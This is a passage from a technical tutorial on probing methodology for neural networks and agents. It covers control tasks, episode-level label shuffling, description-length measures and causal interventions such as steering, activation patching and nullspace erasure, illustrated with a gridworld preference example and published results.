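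expected share of combinations seen = 1 − (1 − 1/10)⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

A probe that memorised perfectly would score almost 100%. With 1,000 combinations, it would have seen only about 5% of them and would score about 71%, hardly better than always answering "satisfied". A low control score would then not be evidence that the probe can't memorise.

### Shuffling whole episodes

Another control shuffles the real labels, which breaks their connection with the hidden states. Shuffling them step by step is a mistake, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and the labels follow trends. The human in the apple game is more likely to be angry late in an episode, so a probe that decoded only the time left would easily score higher than this control. Swapping whole sequences of labels between episodes keeps the trend in the control, so that probe loses its advantage.

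*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used this control on small networks that track a running state, such as how deeply nested the brackets in a sequence are. There were 11 possible depths, so a random guess would be right 9% of the time. But some depths are more common at certain positions, and guessing from position alone was right 24.2% of the time. Jiang shuffled whole sequences of labels ten times. The control probes' average accuracy stayed between 24.1% and 24.4%, while the real probes reached 100%. The control therefore accounted for position, and the real probes were clearly using much more information than position.

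Trends can invalidate a shuffling test. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested for relationships between agents that explored less as they trained. In a control condition with no relationships, the test gave false positives 100% of the time, even when the agents started with different amounts of exploration. The rate was 3.3% when exploration stayed constant and the early part of each run was left out.

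One shuffle isn't enough when there are few independent examples. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested probes that classify people's diagnoses from recordings of brain activity, and shuffled the labels by participant. For Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, 100 shuffles gave an average AUC of 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114, so a single shuffle could easily have given 0.4 or 0.6. The real AUC was 0.860, higher than in any of the shuffles. For Alzheimer's and another form of dementia it was 0.670, and the probability of doing that well by chance was

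p = (1 + shuffles that did at least as well) / (1 + all shuffles) = (1 + 9) / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.099

An AUC of 0.670 might look like a modest success, but nine of the 100 shuffles matched or beat it.

Swapping labels between whole episodes gives a more realistic estimate of what guessing would achieve. It doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise, because the labels in the test set come from unrelated episodes. A researcher therefore needs both this control and the one with fixed random labels.

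### A recipe for the gridworld

For the apple game, the two controls could work like this:

1. Combine the human's colour with the order of the buttons, grouping similar colours so that there are about ten equally common combinations. Check that the human is satisfied about equally often in each.
2. Give each combination a fixed random label at the true frequency. If the human is satisfied in 70% of states, pick seven of the ten combinations at random, label them 1 and label the rest 0.
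3. Relabel every recorded state by its combination. Keep the same hidden states, the same split by episode, and the same 50 training and 500 test examples.
4. Train the same type of probe with the settings chosen for the real labels, and score it in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with at least 20 new sets of random labels. Subtract the average score from the real probe's score to get the selectivity.
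6. Return to the real labels and swap whole label sequences between episodes of similar length, keeping training and test episodes separate. Train and score the probe again, and repeat this 100 times.
7. Report the real score and both control scores, as well as the differences.

If the probe scores nearly as well on the colour labels as on the real ones, it should be smaller. It's also worth testing the real probe on colours that weren't in its training data, where memorising a label for each colour won't help.

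### Controlling for position in a chain of reasoning

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to language models that reason step by step. They took the hidden state at each word or word fragment of a model's reasoning and inserted it into a second run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state 1 if the model then answered correctly and 0 if not. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label on held-out questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

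States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- The origin control gives all states at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can solve it only by working out the position and memorising the label.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe can still predict that rate but can't tell which states succeed.

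| Model | Real AUC | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes could learn position to some extent. The within-position control is more informative because it measures how much position helps predict the real labels. Position helps very little, since an AUC of 0.552 is barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although it was only 0.042 for one of Qwen's tasks.

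These controls rule out position as an explanation for the probe's accuracy, but not question difficulty. Shuffling within a position mixes states from easy and hard questions, so a probe that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones would also have positive selectivity. Scoring the probe separately within each question would rule this out. For agents, the equivalent is to compare states from the same episode or from interactions with the same person.

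### When the hidden state helps with the control task

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that the network being probed may help. Like Hewitt and Liang, they gave every word a random tag, then compared the language model GPT-2 with a copy with random weights. If accuracy on the random tags depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both models.

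| Probe | GPT-2, real tags (%) | GPT-2, random tags (%) | Selectivity | Random weights, real tags (%) | Random weights, random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

The prompting method trains a set of input vectors that make GPT-2 itself produce the tag, instead of training a separate classifier. When GPT-2's weights were random, this method scored 13.1% on the real tags, barely better than always choosing the most common one, so it seems to learn very little by itself. Yet on the trained GPT-2, it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods. Control accuracy fell for every method when the weights were random, so it must depend on the model as well as the probe.

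This objection is correct. To solve a control task, a probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag, and the network can make the word much easier to recognise. Hewitt and Liang used this point themselves when comparing two layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggested that words are harder to identify from the second layer.

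Despite this objection, selectivity still shows how far memorising could explain a particular probe's score on a particular hidden state, which is usually what a researcher needs to know. For example, the multilayer probe on random weights tagged 47.9% of words correctly, and the control score of 45.7% shows that memorising words could account for nearly all of that.

Comparing selectivity between agents is riskier. Suppose probes on two agents both predict the human's satisfaction with 93% accuracy. The first agent's hidden state still contains the colours, and its probe scores 85% on the colour labels. The second agent has discarded the colours, and its probe scores 60%. Their selectivities are 8 and 33 points, even if the agents represent the human equally well. Random colours are no use to an agent, so training may raise selectivity just by removing them from the hidden state. It is therefore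 important to report both scores, not just the difference.

### Selective probes can still read the obvious

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong if it means that the network has learned the property, or even that the probe is reading that property rather than something correlated with it.

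In the apple game with two kinds of human, a probe that reads only the apple count is right 97% of the time. The human is angry in 57% of states, so a probe on the colour labels would score about 57% if the hidden state contained no information about the colours. The apple-count probe would then have a selectivity of about 40 points, although it only reads a number visible on the screen.

A control modelled on Mehrafarin and Konstas's would reveal this shortcut. If the researcher shuffles the anger labels among states with the same apple count, a probe can still score 97%, so the apple-count probe's selectivity falls to zero. A probe that also used the kind of human would score 100% on the real labels, so its selectivity would be 3 points. But if the human's colour shows which kind it is, that information is also on the screen, and the researcher needs an input baseline to tell whether the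 hidden state makes the answer easier to read.

In a similar case, Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context, through an untrained network. A linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly with a selectivity of 20.6, not far below the 26.0 for ELMo's trained first layer. The untrained network had learned nothing about grammar, so the information must have come from the word vectors.

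In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe. Probes distinguished impossible boards from legal ones with an AUC of 1.00 at every layer. Shuffling the labels between boards would presumably reduce the AUC to about 0.5, so the probes would look extremely selective. But most impossible boards have the wrong number of Xs or Os, so anyone could identify them by counting the marks in the prompt. The models also played on impossible boards just as they did on legal ones.

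High selectivity doesn't show that the reward taught the agent anything either. Allchin adapted the hidden-automaton tasks for Qwen2.5 language models, including one where the agent has to make a binary number divisible by 5. After reinforcement learning, probes for the automaton's state were 30 to 43 percentage points more accurate than chance, with selectivities of 0.26 to 0.59. The probes had been about as good before training, and the agents' reward hadn't improved.

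## Counting the data and complexity a probe needs

Hewitt and Liang made their probes more selective by shrinking them or training them on fewer sentences, but a researcher who does this has to choose the probe's size or the number of sentences. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead use a score, measured in bits, that combines the quality of a probe's predictions with its complexity or the amount of data it needs.

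### Sending labels to someone who has the hidden states

Suppose a sender has a list of hidden states with a label for each, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, a binary label costs 1 bit, and a label with K possible values costs log₂ K bits. If both people have the same probe, the sender can use short codes for the labels that the probe makes likely. Each label then costs

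−log₂ p(label | hidden state)

where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A label with a probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 10% costs 3.3 bits. The sum over all labels is the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise during training.

However, the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the sender has to send that too. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels reduces the number of bits needed to send them, but the probe itself takes many bits to describe. Voita and Titov use two codes that account for this.

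With the variational code, the sender transmits the probe first and then the labels. Writing out every weight would be far too expensive. Voita and Titov's main probe had about two million weights, which would take about 66,000 kilobits at 32 bits each, while sending all the labels without a probe takes only about 5,100. The variational code therefore describes each weight by a range of plausible values:

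L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − average over weights θ drawn from β of Σ log₂ p_θ(label | hidden state)

Here α is a distribution over weights that the two people agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved β from α, and gives the number of bits needed to describe the probe. A weight that can vary without making the predictions worse can keep a wide range, so it needs few bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels. Training minimises the sum, so added complexity is only worthwhile if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the first term.

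With the online code, the sender never transmits the weights. The two people agree on the probe's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, and both people train the same probe on it. The sender uses that probe to encode the second block, then both retrain on the two blocks together, and so on:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ (i = 1 to S − 1) log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their hidden states)

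S is the number of blocks, t_i is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and p_i is the probe trained on those labels. This code is the easier one to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

A learning curve plots a probe's performance on new examples against the number of labels it has trained on. If performance is measured as loss in bits, the area under the curve is approximately the length of the online code.

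### Eighty labels

As an invented example, suppose a researcher has 80 binary labels for the apple game and sends them in blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40, once with a probe on the agent's hidden state and once with a probe on the image.

| Block | Labels | Hidden state, bits per label | Hidden state, total bits | Image, bits per label | Image, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
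| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| All | 80 | | 29 | | 41 |

By the last block, both probes have trained on 40 labels and have the same loss, 0.2 bits per label. The online code is still 12 bits shorter for the hidden state because its probe learned the rule from fewer labels. Comparing only the final losses would miss this advantage.

### Results on real and random tags

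Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, in which every word has a fixed random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Task | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Real tags | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| Embedding | Random tags | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
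| First | Real tags | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| First | Random tags | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| Second | Real tags | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| Second | Random tags | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because the embedding identifies the word but contains nothing about the sentence around it, and only the real tags depend on the sentence. But the variational code was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones, since the probe had to memorise a separate answer for each word. The training method for this code also removes units that the probe doesn't need, which left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

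Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten settings, while both codes were always shorter for the real tags. The size of this difference varied more, because the online code ranged from 163 to 173 kilobits for the real tags but from 275 to 438 for the random tags. A researcher comparing this difference between two agents should therefore use the same probe settings for both.

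In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. First-layer probes for part of speech were 97.8% accurate on the trained network and 95.7% accurate on the copy. The online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, a much clearer difference.

The embedding layer needed 462 kilobits. An untrained layer with random weights reduced that by 168 kilobits and the trained layer reduced it by 270, so most of the saving didn't require training. An untrained baseline is therefore as important for description length as for accuracy. Voita and Titov describe the gain from context in the untrained network as less than half of the trained network's, but they measure it by compression, the length of the code without a probe divided by the length with one. By that measure, the untrained layer raised the score from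 24.5 to 38.5 and the trained layer raised it to 58.8.

The two codes don't always give the same ranking either. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code for ELMo's second layer was shorter with training than without it (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly longer (56.8 against 54.3).

### One point on the learning curve

In the gridworld, Wichers trained every probe on 50 labels. The probe on the hidden state scored 0.13 higher in AUC than the probe on the image. This is evidence that a probe needs fewer labels when trained on the hidden state, but a comparison at a single number of labels doesn't show how many fewer, or whether the image probe could reach the same AUC with more labels.

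Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that a single point can be misleading. They trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from raw pixels, an autoencoder trained on the digits, and the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs.

| What the probe reads | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
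|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder was the best input and the pixels were by far the worst. With about 32,000, the pixels did better than the autoencoder. The last column gives ε sample complexity, Whitney and colleagues' term for the number of labels a probe needs to reach a chosen loss ε. This is probably the most useful number for anyone paying for labels. Here, the network trained on photographs reduced the labels needed by a factor of about nine.

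The same measure works with other scores that improve with more data, so in the gridworld the target could be an AUC of 0.93. The researcher would train image probes on increasing numbers of labels (50, 100, 200 and so on) until one reached that score. This would have been easy, because the simulated human could supply as many labels as needed. If the image probe needed 100 labels, using the agent would be a very indirect way to save 50 labels. Wichers's proposal would look much better if the image probe needed 5,000.

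The follow-up, *Extraction of human preferences*, also used 50 training labels throughout. The tie between fine-tuning and the image baseline in VizDoom was therefore observed only at that number of labels, and the two methods might have performed very differently with 10 labels or 500.

Labels used for tuning should count too, including the 100 labels Wichers used each time to choose a probe's settings. In the online code, the receiver can't choose settings using labels that haven't arrived yet.

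### The probe's rule can change with more labels

A probe trained on few labels may also learn a different rule from one trained on many. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with the same trade-off as in the variational code. For N labels, the expected total is

cost of describing the rule + N × average cost of a label under that rule

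When N is small, the first term dominates and the simplest rule scores best, even if it is a shortcut. A more complex rule scores better only when there are enough labels for its better predictions to outweigh its longer description.

In the apple game with two kinds of human, the apple count alone predicts anger in 97% of states. The uncertainty is all in the 30% of states with 4 to 6 apples, where the human is angry nine times out of ten. A probe that uses only the count therefore has a loss of at least

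0.3 × 0.47 = 0.14 bits per label

Suppose a rule that also uses the kind of human takes 20 more bits to describe. It saves only 7 bits on 50 labels, so it needs about 142 labels to make up for its extra length. A probe trained on a random sample of 50 will probably learn to use only the count, even if the agent's hidden state clearly identifies the human. If the probe then failed on the states where the two humans differ, we would learn little about the agent.

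More labels aren't always better, though. Marty and colleagues built images of digits in which the digit's shape determined the label, its colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and a small watermark was a more complex clue that a network could use only by memorising many patterns. The theory predicts that a network trained on little data will use the colour. With a lot of data, it may start to rely on the watermarks, which can fail in a new environment. The networks they trained switched features as the theory predicted. This is another reason to test preference probes on people who weren't in the training data.

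### Separating the cost of learning from the cost of the labels

If some uncertainty about the labels always remains, the online code keeps growing with the dataset even after the probe has stopped improving. Dividing the length of the code without a probe by the length of the online code gives a compression score, which only partly corrects for dataset size. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this score to compare how efficiently networks encode features of speech sounds in different languages, with datasets of different sizes. In the 80-label example, the scores are 80/29 = 2.8 for the hidden state and 80/41 = 2.0 for the image. Adding 720 labels that take 0.2 bits each under both codes raises the scores to 4.6 and 4.3. The difference between the scores shrinks, although neither probe has improved and the hidden state's code is still 12 bits shorter than the image's.

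Whitney and colleagues therefore proposed surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a chosen target ε:

SDL = Σ over i of max(0, expected loss after training on i labels − ε)

With a target of 0.2 bits in the 80-label example, the surplus is 13 bits for the hidden state and 25 for the image. Further labels at 0.2 bits each add nothing to either surplus. If a probe never reaches the target with the available data, the result is only a lower bound, and the researcher should report it as one.

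Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a variant to study whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. Instead of a chosen target, they subtract the final model's own loss on test data:

EDL = online code length − number of labels × final test loss

The excess is easy to compute but can mislead when comparing probes. If every example has an independent random label, the probe learns nothing that generalises, so the excess is about zero. A representation from which a probe learns nothing can therefore have a lower excess than one from which it learns a lot. In the gridworld, the autoencoder might look excellent because its probe learned so little. Researchers who use this measure should also report the final loss. Surplus description length avoids the problem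 by measuring every probe against the same target loss.

A third option is to subtract the final probe's loss on its own training labels from the online code length. Voita and Titov interpret the difference as the part of the code that describes the probe, although nobody transmits the probe's weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a condition that roughly requires the model to fit its training labels well without the weights almost uniquely identifying those labels. The condition fails for models that underfit or strongly memorise. The difference was negative for three of the 99 networks they trained on an image dataset, so it couldn't be an upper bound on their description length, and all three had underfitted badly. A large probe on a control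 task may instead break the condition through memorisation, since its weights mostly record the labels.

### Choices that change the total

Block sizes affect the result, especially with few labels. If the researcher in the 80-label example used two blocks of 40, the first would take 40 bits to encode and the second 8, for both the hidden state and the image. The 12-bit difference would disappear, because it all came from probes trained on fewer than 40 labels. Voita and Titov started with a block of 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total at each step, which works well with 950,000 labels but not with 50. Researchers with few labels should use small early blocks and publish the whole learning curve.

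For agents, each block should also consist of complete episodes, for the same reason that a train/test split should keep episodes whole. Otherwise the code will be too short.

Dataset size can reverse the ranking of two layers. When Whitney and colleagues measured ELMo's description length for part of speech, the embedding layer's code was 12% shorter than the first layer's with 461 examples but 76% longer with 474,838. They also warn that on small datasets the length varies a lot with the order of the examples. Averaging over many orders reduces this variation.

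Voita and Titov found that description length is less sensitive to probe size than accuracy is, but a researcher still has to choose a family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues point this out and describe description length and usable information as complementary, since usable information depends on the best probe in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that probe. They add that conditional probing also works with description length. In the gridworld, it would measure how many fewer bits are needed to encode the labels given both the image and the hidden state than given the image alone.

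The online code also isn't the best choice for every comparison. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* reports that when a simple version of it is used to choose between statistical models, the error rate falls more slowly as the data grows than with other codes. That result concerns small textbook models, but it is a reason to be wary of differences of a few bits.

### Easy to learn but not used

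*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length to study how language models encode gender, and describes it as measuring the effort needed to extract the information. The probe makes that effort, so in the apple game it might learn the human's colour from a handful of labels because the colour passes straight through the network, even if the colour has no effect on what the agent does. The label for anger could have a short code for the same reason.

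Language models can also contain information that a probe can read easily but that doesn't show up in their answers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal which capabilities a request calls for. On the main test set, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got the full set of labels right for 94.0% of requests, compared with 68.0% when the model itself answered after being given four examples. Part of that gap may come from the probe having more training examples. But a developer who saw only the probe's score would have overestimated how well the model could use this information when asked.

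## Intervening on the hidden state to test whether the agent uses the preference

A probe may need very few labels to decode a preference from the hidden state even if the agent's actions don't depend on it. To test whether they do, a researcher has to change the represented preference while the agent runs and see whether its actions change. If raising the represented anger makes the apple-collecting agent go to the fence earlier, that is evidence that the agent uses the representation. If its behavior doesn't change, either the agent doesn't use the representation or the edit missed the part it uses.

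### Steering, swapping and erasure

All three interventions usually start from a direction v in the hidden state, such as the weights of a linear probe scaled to length 1. A hidden state's reading along v is the dot product of the two.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

new state = hidden state + strength × v

Swapping takes the reading from another run. (Researchers also call this activation patching or an interchange intervention.) The researcher runs the agent once with an angry human, the source, and once with a calm one, the target, then gives the target the source's reading:

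new state = target + (v · source − v · target) × v

Erasure, in its simplest form, deletes the reading:

new state = hidden state − (v · hidden state) × v

For example, take a hidden state of just two numbers, (1, 3), with v = (0.6, 0.8) and a source state of (6, 3).

| Intervention | New state | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Steering with strength 2 | (2.2, 4.6) | 5 |
| Swapping | (2.8, 5.4) | 6 |
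| Erasure | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

With steering, the researcher chooses the size of the change and can easily make it too large. Swapping uses only readings that the agent produced itself, and because the researcher knows what the source run was like, they can make a definite prediction and check it. Erasing the preference by setting its reading to 0 can also steer the agent, because 0 isn't necessarily neutral. If the readings average 3 in calm states and 8 in angry ones, 0 corresponds to a calmer state than almost any the agent has met. Setting the reading to its average over all states avoids this.

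Barez and colleagues distinguish erasure, which tests what happens when the information is gone, from swapping, which tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. For example, an agent that can judge anger from either the apple count or the human's expression might respond when either one is edited but still cope when either one is erased.

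A researcher can also swap the whole hidden state. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), recurrent agents typically took about 250 steps to converge on a solution within an episode. Starting them with a hidden state from an episode that had already converged cut this to about 50. This shows that the hidden state contained the solution, but not which dimensions encoded it. Randomising only the dimensions identified by the paper's correlation analysis brought the time back to about 250 steps, which shows that the effect depended on those dimensions.

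### Making a Sokoban agent take the long way round

The best example to follow when testing for preferences is Bush and colleagues' study of a Sokoban agent, because it goes beyond probes to interventions that change the agent's behavior over whole episodes. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each of the three recurrent layers in its network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

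Besides the probes for box pushes, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto a given square, and from which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never. The smallest had only 160 parameters and, like the box-push probes, clearly outperformed the same kind of probe trained on the observation.

A linear probe has one set of weights for each answer, and each set can serve as a steering direction. To make the agent represent "never" at a certain square, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the memory at that square. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type.

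Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added "never" along the short route at every step. They also added the direction of the long route at its first square, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five probes.

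| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe directions worked better than the random ones in every case, but the random directions still did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. For the agent's route in the third layer, they averaged 27.8 with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random sets must have worked on more than two-thirds of the levels. The random directions probably did well because these levels have just two good routes. An edit that only disrupts the squares on the short route leaves the agent with the long one, regardless of what the edit represents in the network.

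The box levels in the third layer are the most convincing result, since random edits rarely worked there and probe directions usually did. Bush and colleagues also steered the agent towards correct solutions in levels it normally fails. This strengthens the evidence, because random damage seldom makes an agent better at a puzzle.

A follow-up shows how much the success rate depends on where researchers test. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to change the next action of another Sokoban agent with the same architecture at 10,000 ordinary steps. Directions from box-movement probes worked 82.5% of the time, but those from agent-movement probes worked only 20.7% of the time. The researchers had also found individual memory channels that store the planned moves. Editing the agent-movement channels directly worked 53.2% of the time. According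 to the paper, these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

A representation of the agent's own route can look almost decisive on levels built around a choice of route and rather weak on ordinary steps. For a preference, the right test states are those where it should make a difference, and a low success rate in other states isn't a failure.

### Why deleting one direction proves little

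Many researchers test whether a network needs some information by deleting the probe's direction and measuring the drop in performance. Jiang shows with a tiny example why this doesn't work. Suppose the label y is 0 or 1 and the hidden state contains it twice:

hidden state = (y, y)

A probe that uses the first number has the direction (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second number. If the next layer uses the first number, performance collapses even though the second still contains y. The deletion doesn't change the network's behaviour if the next layer uses the second number, even though the network depends on y completely. The size of the drop in performance therefore doesn't show whether the network needs the information.

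Real networks can retain information after the direction a probe uses to read it is deleted. Jiang deleted probe directions from small networks that track a running state, then trained new probes on what was left. Probe accuracy for the nesting depth of brackets in a transformer was 1.000 before and after. For whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even in a Mamba network, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value. The information was still there on the bracket task even though deleting the single direction reduced the networks' performance by close to a third, a drop many people would have taken as proof that the information was necessary and now gone.

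The check requires training another probe on the edited states. If that probe is as accurate as the original, the edit hasn't erased the property.

### Erasing until no linear probe works

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already used a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the hidden states onto the probe's nullspace, which is the set of states where the probe's weighted sums are all zero. This deletes every direction that the probe used.
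3. Train a new linear probe on the result and delete its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.

They then ran the rest of the network, BERT, on the edited states and measured its performance on its normal task, predicting words. Its accuracy before any edits was 94%. For each property, they also deleted the same number of random directions, because removing a large part of a hidden state harms performance whatever that part contains. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

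| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
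| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the most useful for interpreting a probe score. Probes detected where phrases start and end far better than chance, yet erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When the word BERT had to predict was hidden, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. The network may therefore use a property in one situation and not in another.

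Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the first row is weak evidence for that. Deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden state leaves only 30, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. The rows for part of speech are much stronger evidence because random deletion did far less damage there.

A further check was whether the erasure removed only the intended property. The researchers gave the network the true value of the property as an extra input and retrained its later layers. Restoring the coarse part of speech raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the loss of that property could explain the damage. When grammatical relations had been erased, restoring them brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so that erasure had removed other information as well. Some scores end up above the original 94% because the retraining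 itself helps a little.

Jiang used the same erasure on two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after further training on the odd-or-even task. The loss is relative to the accuracy above guessing:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − guessing)

Erasure lowered performance by 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, whereas deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03 in both models. Deleting a single direction had almost no effect on this task, so that test would have suggested that the representation didn't affect performance. The erasure was incomplete, since new probes fell to chance accuracy in only 4 of the 16 pretrained networks Jiang tested, and a complete erasure might have lowered performance even more. The results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

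The size of the deleted subspace also matters. The erasure removed up to 256 of 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random dimensions lowered Pythia's performance on the bracket task by 0.42. Jiang therefore recommends comparing networks at the same number of deleted directions. In the small transformer, deleting 32 probe directions lowered performance on brackets by 0.83, while deleting 32 random ones lowered it by 0.04. This is much easier to interpret than the result of deleting 100 directions from a layer with 128 dimensions.

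One network in Jiang's study is a rare example of a model that didn't need information a probe could read. After erasing only 23 directions from its hidden state, a new probe scored 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, and the network performed as well as before. The network may still have kept the information in a form that linear probes can't read.

### Cleaner erasure and its limits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) report in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that repeated deletion also makes random changes to the hidden states, and that two alternatives are more precise. Mean projection deletes the direction between the two classes' average hidden states. LEACE calculates in one step what to remove so that linear probes can no longer detect the property.

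In the (y, y) example, the average state is (0, 0) for one class and (1, 1) for the other. Deleting the direction between these averages removes both copies, and every state becomes (0, 0). Deleting one direction can therefore be enough, but a probe's weights often give the wrong direction. It is still worth training a new probe afterwards to check that the information is gone.

None of these methods reliably removes information that only a nonlinear probe can read. If the hidden state in the lamp example contained just the two input bits, satisfied and unsatisfied states would have the same average. Linear erasure would therefore remove nothing, and the agent's later layers could still combine the two bits and use the result.

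*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring whether an edit completely changes the target property and how little it changes other properties. The researcher measures both with probes that were not used to make the edit. The paper calls the second measure selectivity, but it is different from the selectivity of control tasks. In the apple game, an edit that targets anger should leave probes for the time left and the agent's position about as accurate as before.

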